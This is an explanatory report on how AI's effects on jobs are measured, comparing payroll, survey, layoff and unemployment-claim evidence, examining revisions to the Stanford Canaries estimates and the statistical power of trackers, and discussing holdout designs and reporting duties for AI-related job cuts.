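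Humlum and Vestergaard argue that hidden effects on non-adopters must be small. In their model, adopters affect other firms only when their own employment or pay changes, and neither changed. In their survey, 99.5 per cent of non-users also said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is a good argument against large losses at rival firms, but it doesn't exclude hiring freezes based on expectations, because a manager can read about AI and stop recruiting even if no competitor has adopted it. The survey also covered only people with jobs, so it missed graduates whom nobody had hired.

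The same reasoning limits how much of the US shortfall in junior employment adopters can explain. If the firms that advertised for integrators held 16 per cent of junior jobs and cut them by 9 per cent, total junior employment would be about 1.4 per cent lower (0.16 × 0.09). The payroll records show a 19 per cent shortfall among 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations. The two figures cover different groups of workers, but most of the shortfall would still need another explanation, such as unrecorded AI use, expectations or causes unrelated to AI.

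The periods also differ. The Danish records end in 2024, the year the decline within US firms first became statistically clear, and the US shortfall has grown since.

### What executives report

Surveys ask managers directly how their headcount differs from what it would have been without AI, which researchers otherwise have to estimate. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the past three years and the next three. According to the paper's summary, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm so far. The executives expected modest falls in employment over the next three years.

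In a separate survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also found that companies on balance expected small near-term reductions in employment. Larger companies planned to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones planned to add technical staff.

The survey answers are consistent with the Danish records, in which adoption made no visible difference to total hours. They are also consistent with the fall in junior jobs that Hosseini and Lichtinger found, because the adopters in that study were only 3.7 per cent of firms. Even if a survey included all of them and every one reported a cut, more than 90 per cent of firms could still report no effect.

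An executive's estimate is also a guess about what would have happened without AI. A manager who never opened a vacancy because a chatbot helped the team cope may not think of that as a job lost to AI. Conversely, an executive may blame AI for a fall in staffing that a slump in sales caused.

Using the Census Bureau survey, Bonney and colleagues report that reductions in employment were rare, at 2 per cent, while 66 per cent of firms used AI to support people in their tasks. In their regressions, however, falling employment was associated with using AI in more business functions and investing in it operationally, but not with use by individual workers once they allowed for those two factors. That would fit both the Danish result, which is mostly about people using chatbots, and the US result for firms that hired specialists to integrate AI. These are associations, though, and shrinking firms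 may have been more willing to reorganise around AI.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes the best-known monthly count of US layoffs by the reason employers give. The count is based on announced cuts, so it depends on what companies choose to publish, and small firms seldom announce cuts. Companies may also carry out announced cuts slowly, abandon them or complete them partly through voluntary departures.

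The employer's stated reason is the weakest part of a layoff record, because nobody checks it. *AI washing* means blaming AI for job cuts that have another cause. A company that hired too many people in 2021 or lost a large customer has to explain its cuts to investors, and "we are becoming more efficient with AI" sounds better than "we misjudged demand". Some companies also cut staff to pay for data centres and AI software, so those layoffs result from AI even though it did not take over the work.

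Hosseini and Lichtinger note that prominent US companies changed their hiring in early 2023 and gave generative AI as the reason. They treat this as a sign that firms were acting on expectations about AI. It also fits AI washing, where firms blame AI for decisions made for other reasons, since interest rates were rising and many technology firms wanted to shrink anyway. The announcements alone can't separate the two explanations, but later records could help, for example by showing whether a company refilled the posts, sent the work abroad or produced as much as before with fewer people.

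Other companies have reason not to say they are replacing people with software, because doing so risks a dispute with staff and bad publicity. Many never need to say anything, because they can reduce their workforce by leaving posts empty. Suppose one company loses 60 junior employees a year to resignations and promotions, and hires only 40 replacements because AI does some of the work. Another dismisses 50 people after losing a contract and blames AI. A count of layoffs attributed to AI would wrongly include those 50 jobs and miss the 20 that AI did remove.

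Research on hiring suggests that the omission is large. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78 per cent of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In their own data, the fall in junior employment at adopting firms came from slower hiring, and the rate at which juniors left those firms fell relative to other firms.

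## What AI impact monitoring should measure

Layoff announcements don't count the vacancies that companies never open, so anyone following AI's effect on work also needs regular figures on hiring and employment. Several research groups now publish such figures and update them every few weeks or months, much faster than academic papers appear. The best-known trackers show where employment, unemployment or AI use is changing, but they don't identify the cause.

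### What the existing trackers record

The broadest monitoring project is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, a set of dashboards on employment, AI adoption and economic growth. One dashboard tracks twelve signs of explosive growth and so far shows no decisive evidence of it. The best known, the Canaries Dashboard, presents the ADP payroll records used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* as monthly charts by age and AI exposure. Anything that hurt AI-exposed jobs more than others after 2022 affects these charts, even if it had nothing to do with AI.

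Small movements in the dashboard can produce opposite headlines. *Canaries Dashboard*, the monthly summary by ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 per cent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. The June summary's title reported a contraction. The gap in growth between exposed and other jobs is more informative than the sign. In July, employment in the least exposed occupations grew by 1.1 per cent, so the gap was one percentage point.

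Employment of 22–25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs was 3 per cent lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall. These falls are not independent of one another, because consecutive year-on-year changes share eleven of their twelve months. A single bad autumn can therefore keep the year-on-year change negative for a year.

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how quickly the *occupational mix*, the share of US workers in each occupation, has changed since ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the occupations most at risk, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI spread through workplaces. An update that Fortune (2026) reported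 in February found no change in how long people from jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Yale's results are good evidence against a large upheaval, but the occupational mix would barely register a loss confined to young people. In the ADP sample, 22–25-year-olds hold 7 per cent of jobs, and about 57 per cent of those were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 per cent shortfall there would affect this share of all jobs:

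0.07 × 0.57 × 0.19 = 0.008

That is 0.8 per cent over three and a half years. The Yale and Stanford results can therefore both be right.

The Anthropic Economic Index, the classification of Claude conversations that the payroll study used, measures Claude use, not employment. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combined the index's figures with estimates of what language models could do to produce a score called *observed exposure*. The index can show that programmers delegate more work to Claude than nurses do. It can't show whether any employer then hired fewer programmers, and it misses people who use other companies' chatbots.

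### California's unemployment claims

California's tracker counts people who have lost a job. They choose their last occupation from a list when they claim unemployment insurance. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI exposure scores for each occupation, the β score of Eloundou and colleagues and one drawn from Claude conversations. Occupations in the top quarter of scores count as highly exposed.

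On the β score, highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8 per cent of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3 per cent in 2023–2025, an increase that was not statistically significant. Among exposed workers with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and had fallen to about 16,000 by May 2026.

The technology layoffs of 2023 explain the early peak better than AI does. Hyman and colleagues make a similar point about the initial rise, but they find the high level in 2025 and 2026 harder to attribute to the pandemic. Their San Francisco Bay Area data also give reason for caution in attributing the rise to AI, because the average exposure of claimants there began to increase several months before ChatGPT was released.

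To check that the tracker could detect AI layoffs, the researchers chose six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. They took the planned layoff dates from the notices that US law requires in advance. Claims from these employers had been about 100 a week and rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people from jobs highly exposed to AI. About 58 per cent of the dismissed staff claimed within ten weeks.

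This test shows that the tracker picks up mass layoffs quickly, but not that it can identify AI as the cause. A company that dismissed hundreds of programmers after losing a contract would produce the same spike. Running the test on layoffs from 2019, or on layoffs at similar companies that gave other reasons, would add a placebo test.

The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) also can't be used to test the payroll findings on young workers. Like the national claims data, it mostly misses graduates who never found a first job, and it leaves people aged 16 to 25 out of its charts because their numbers are too small and erratic.

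### How the Canaries headline went from 13 to 19 per cent

Stanford's payroll study has had three headline figures, and the third uses a different measure from the first two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported estimates that adjusted for shocks to whole firms. In August 2026 they switched to the simple shortfall against less exposed workers, so the three figures can't be read as steady growth in one number.

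| Version | Data to | Adjusted for firm shocks | Simple shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | **13%** | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | **16%** | not given |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 6.6% (most exposed fifth), 10.7% (next fifth) | **19%** |

The headline figures are in bold. The shortfall grew by 4 points in eleven months on the simple measure. Subtracting 13 from 19 would give 6 points, which overstates the growth by half.

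The firm-adjusted column is more troubling. An appendix separates the effect of the latest version's looser rules for including firms from the effect of its improved occupation codes and newer data. The figures are in log points.

| | August 2025 release | New data, old rules | New data, looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −11.7 | −5.3 (not significant) | −6.8 |
| Next fifth | −10.5 | −12.8 | −11.3 |

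With the same rules for including firms, the estimate for the most exposed fifth fell by more than half, even though the simple shortfall had widened over the eleven months added to the data. The estimate for the next fifth hardly changed. One possible reason is that the new codes moved some shrinking occupations between the two groups, but the appendix doesn't test this.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simple measure because it requires no modelling choices. It still depends on choices such as where to divide the exposure groups, which ages to include and which month to start from, but readers can see those choices and recalculate the figure. To follow the trend, dashboard readers should use the simple series and compare it only with its own earlier values. The revisions suggest that the effect within firms is between about 5 and 13 per cent, and sampling error would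 widen that range.

### The payroll gap against a national survey

ADP's customers are not a cross-section of American employers. Large firms and manufacturers are over-represented, and so are occupations with high AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large household survey that the US Census Bureau runs every year. For workers aged 22 to 25, they calculated employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth:

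| Source | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | −0.132 | not given |
| Survey, all employed | −0.022 | −0.055 to +0.011 |
| Survey, full-time employees only | −0.019 | −0.059 to +0.020 |

The payroll gap is 13 percentage points and the survey gap is about 2. Differences in the kinds of worker covered explain almost none of the discrepancy (third row).

Industry mix explains only a little more of the difference between the ADP and survey results. About 34 per cent of young workers in the ADP sample are in professional, information and financial services, where exposed jobs did worst, against 22 per cent in the survey. Averaging the ADP gaps across five broad sectors gives about −0.126 when weighted by ADP's sector shares and −0.109 when weighted by the survey's. The calculation is rough because exposed and unexposed jobs are spread unevenly across sectors, but it leaves most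 of the difference unexplained.

The payroll and survey gaps are close in professional, information and financial services, at −0.231 and −0.213. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the payroll gap is −0.074 but the survey gap is +0.245, meaning that exposed jobs grew faster in the survey.

Part of that disagreement comes from a change in the survey's weights, the number of Americans each respondent represents. The Census Bureau revised the weights for 2024 after improving its estimates of immigration. The revision mostly affected people who live in someone else's household, who make up 73 per cent of young workers in the least exposed jobs and 62 per cent in the most exposed. The average weight of young workers in the least exposed jobs therefore fell by more, which made employment in these jobs appear to grow more slowly and narrowed the gap with the most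 exposed jobs.

Without weights, the overall national gap is −0.047 instead of −0.022, a change larger than the weighted estimate. In education, health and public administration, the gap falls from +0.245 to +0.112. Unweighted counts are also flawed, because they reflect who happened to answer the survey.

Young workers in exposed jobs probably did fall behind nationally, and the payroll figure is a reasonable guide for office-based industries. The 19 per cent shortfall describes ADP's customers, and applying it to all young Americans in exposed jobs would probably overstate their losses. The survey data in this comparison end in 2024, before much of the later widening.

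### What a survey can detect

The survey interval includes zero, so a headline could fairly report "no significant gap". Whether that is reassuring depends on how large a gap the survey could have found. A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so half its width gives the standard error:

(0.011 + 0.055) ÷ 2 ÷ 1.96 = 0.017

The usual standard for a reliable test is 80 per cent *power*, meaning that the test finds a real effect four times in five. The smallest effect that meets this standard is about 2.8 standard errors, the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent:

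2.8 × 0.017 ≈ 0.047

The survey would therefore reliably detect only gaps of about 4.7 percentage points or more. If the true gap were 2.2 points, as estimated, the survey would produce a significant result only about one time in four. Reliably detecting a 2-point gap would take between five and six times as many respondents, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

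The same calculation shows that the survey was large enough to detect the payroll result, since a national gap of 13 points would be nearly eight standard errors from zero. The two sources therefore differ, but the survey is still consistent with a gap of up to about 5 points.

Monthly surveys are much noisier. The Current Population Survey includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month. With 35 people, random sampling alone gives an error of about 17 per cent in the count (1 ÷ √35). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found swings of 20 per cent or more from month to month.

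Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used this survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points but didn't change the conclusion. This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse, but readers need to know the smallest rise the study could have detected to judge what size of effect it rules out. Trackers that report "no significant change" should publish that figure too.

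### Practices that follow from past failures

Researchers have often reached different answers because they chose different comparison groups. In the freelance studies, web developers gained work relative to construction designers but would probably have lost it relative to photographers. A tracker's publishers can avoid making such choices after seeing the result by announcing the comparison group, exposure score, starting month and test before the next release. They should keep to that plan for at least a year and publish any new measure beside the old one, as Stanford partly did by giving the 15 per cent figure.

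Announcing the test also limits false alarms. A tracker that tests for a change every month, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, has this chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests are independent:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

Overlapping data make the real chance of a false alarm lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. California's tracker divides claims into 14 regions, 20 industries and four levels of education, and testing all 38 groups at the 5 per cent level would produce about two false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. The Bay Area and the technology industries are sensible places to look first, but the finding would be stronger if the researchers had named them in advance.

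Confounders are easier to handle if the publishers record them as they happen. A log beside each series should include interest-rate changes, new platform rules and every change in counting, with the expected direction of the effect. These entries, mostly from the trackers themselves, show how varied counting changes can be:

| When | Change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 data | Census Bureau revises the American Community Survey's weights | Narrows the gap for exposed young workers |
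| September 2025 | Google stops showing 100 results on one page | Raises reported click rates |
| Releases after March 2025 | Anthropic Economic Index adds use by software developers' programs to use of the chatbot | Shifts the mix of tasks without any change in behaviour |
| August 2026 | Canaries researchers match occupations to exposure scores differently | Changes the within-firm estimates |
| September 2026 | California's monthly summary mixes seasonally adjusted and unadjusted figures | Reverses the direction of the change |

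In that September summary, the California Policy Lab described a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims from exposed occupations, but the unadjusted figures beneath it fell by 4.4 per cent on one exposure measure and 9.1 per cent on the other. By October all the figures were adjusted, and exposed claims had fallen by 1.3 per cent. Web traffic data need the same kind of log, because improving a bot filter can look like a loss of readers.

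A single outcome can also mislead. Anyone watching only employment would have dated the start of the slump in exposed work to ChatGPT, although job adverts had peaked months earlier. Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend five things for any monitoring programme:

- pay as well as the number of jobs;
- job postings as well as employment;
- several measures of AI exposure and use;
- research on how exposure leads to gains or losses;
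- new kinds of work, and changes in the tasks within each occupation.

Pay can help distinguish a fall in demand for workers from a fall in supply. If employers want fewer junior programmers, pay should weaken along with employment, whereas if fewer people want those jobs, pay should rise as employment falls. In the payroll data, base pay followed similar paths in occupations exposed to AI and in others. This doesn't show whether demand fell, because employers rarely cut salaries, the records leave out bonuses and shares, and average pay rises automatically when a firm stops hiring beginners. Starting pay avoids the last problem, and for young workers it had no obvious link with exposure.

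Monitoring should also measure hires and moves between jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that rates of finding and switching jobs fell more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. These workers also changed activities within their jobs more often. Total employment figures could miss both changes.

Job postings are the fastest measure to react and the least stable. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at −40 per cent in July 2026 and −29 per cent in September. Employers may have started advertising again, or the change may reflect noise or a difference in what the company collected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research in which AI led employers to post more vacancies that they were less committed to filling, so AI may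 be weakening the link between postings and jobs. A change in postings is a reason to check the hiring figures a few months later.

Trackers should show several measures of AI exposure and use, because the choice of measure can reverse the result, as it did in the Swedish job adverts. In the payroll data, five alternative exposure scores all showed employment falling among young workers in the most exposed fifth, by 10 to 13 per cent. Measures of use are harder to reconcile. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab shows the share of Americans using generative AI at work falling in one survey and still rising in two others. In its July edition, Revelio Labs also found that employment patterns differed between exposure and actual adoption.

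AI use can also vary by place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped US states by how much their residents used Claude, and found that employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states with the highest use. This could be an effect of AI or of the end of the technology boom, because states that adopt AI early tend to have many technology companies.

Publishing data from the years before ChatGPT is as important as publishing data from the years after. The California charts omit March 2020 to January 2022 because pandemic claims would dwarf those in other months, but this removes much of the period in which exposed and other jobs were already diverging. A second chart on a different scale, or one of each group's share of claims, would show that period. Charts that set November 2022 to 100 should also have a version with an earlier base month, because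 an unusually quiet base month makes every later month look worse.

California's published counts change as late claims arrive, and the Canaries estimates changed when the occupation codes did. If publishers keep a dated copy of every release, outsiders can run the old method on new data and the new method on old data to separate real changes from revisions.

### Building a comparison into the launch

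None of these practices replaces a proper comparison group, but the companies that launch AI products can create one. Because ChatGPT reached most of the world on one day, many studies have had to rely on exposure scores. If Google had introduced AI Overviews in randomly chosen regions over a year, researchers would not have needed to use German Wikipedia readers as a comparison group for American readers.

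A cheaper alternative is a *holdout*, a small random group that gets the feature later than everyone else. Its required size depends on how much people differ. Suppose that the standard deviation of visits to other websites per user is twice the average, and that the company wants to detect a change of 2 per cent with 80 per cent power. If everyone else forms a very large comparison group, the holdout needs about:

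(2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.02)² = 78,400 people

For a service with 10 million users, that is less than 1 per cent. Keeping the group for a year instead of two weeks would also show how habits change. An employer could similarly give a new AI tool to randomly chosen teams first and compare their later recruitment with that of the other teams. But it would need many teams, because people in one team affect each other's work.

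Like the browser-extension experiment, a holdout can't measure effects that reach everyone, such as websites closing for lack of visitors. Randomizing launches by region or country comes closer, but leaves far fewer units to compare.

### Data access

Little of the data behind these trackers is open. ADP's payroll records are confidential, and ADP, which also helps fund the lab, can review the Stanford paper to prevent their disclosure. Anyone can download the monthly results by occupation, and the researchers provide their code on request, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the original records. Even the researchers can't link the payrolls to evidence of which firms adopted AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities.

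AI companies mostly publish summaries, such as Anthropic's figures by task and by state and OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT. Neither lets outsiders follow a particular employer's staffing before and after it starts using the product. Among platforms, Stack Exchange publishes its posts and Wikipedia publishes its page views, which is one reason researchers study them so often. Google has not released the click data behind its claims about search traffic.

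Government data are more accessible but lack essential details. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) reviews the federal data collections relevant to AI at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would cover every job, be updated often, and record age and occupation. The administrative records that Tucker used at the Census Bureau cover far more employers than ADP's data but don't include occupations. Adding an occupation code to the wage reports that employers already file would close much of that gap.

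### Duties to report AI job cuts

In March 2025, New York State's labour department added a question about automation to the notice that larger employers must file before a mass layoff. Employers are asked whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the cuts and, if so, which technology. According to press reports in early 2026, no employer had ticked the box in almost a year.

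That result can't show that AI caused no layoffs, because employers may not want the publicity, and the form doesn't cover slower hiring.

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which went to committee. If passed, it would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI. They would also report the positions they had left unfilled and the people they had hired or were retraining for the same reason.

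Counting unfilled positions would address the biggest omission in layoff data. But the bill, like New York's form, relies on employers to name the cause. Employers can report more dependably when they introduced an AI tool, which occupations use it and how many people they hired each month. With those facts, researchers could estimate the tool's effect on hiring by comparing firms that adopted it at different times.
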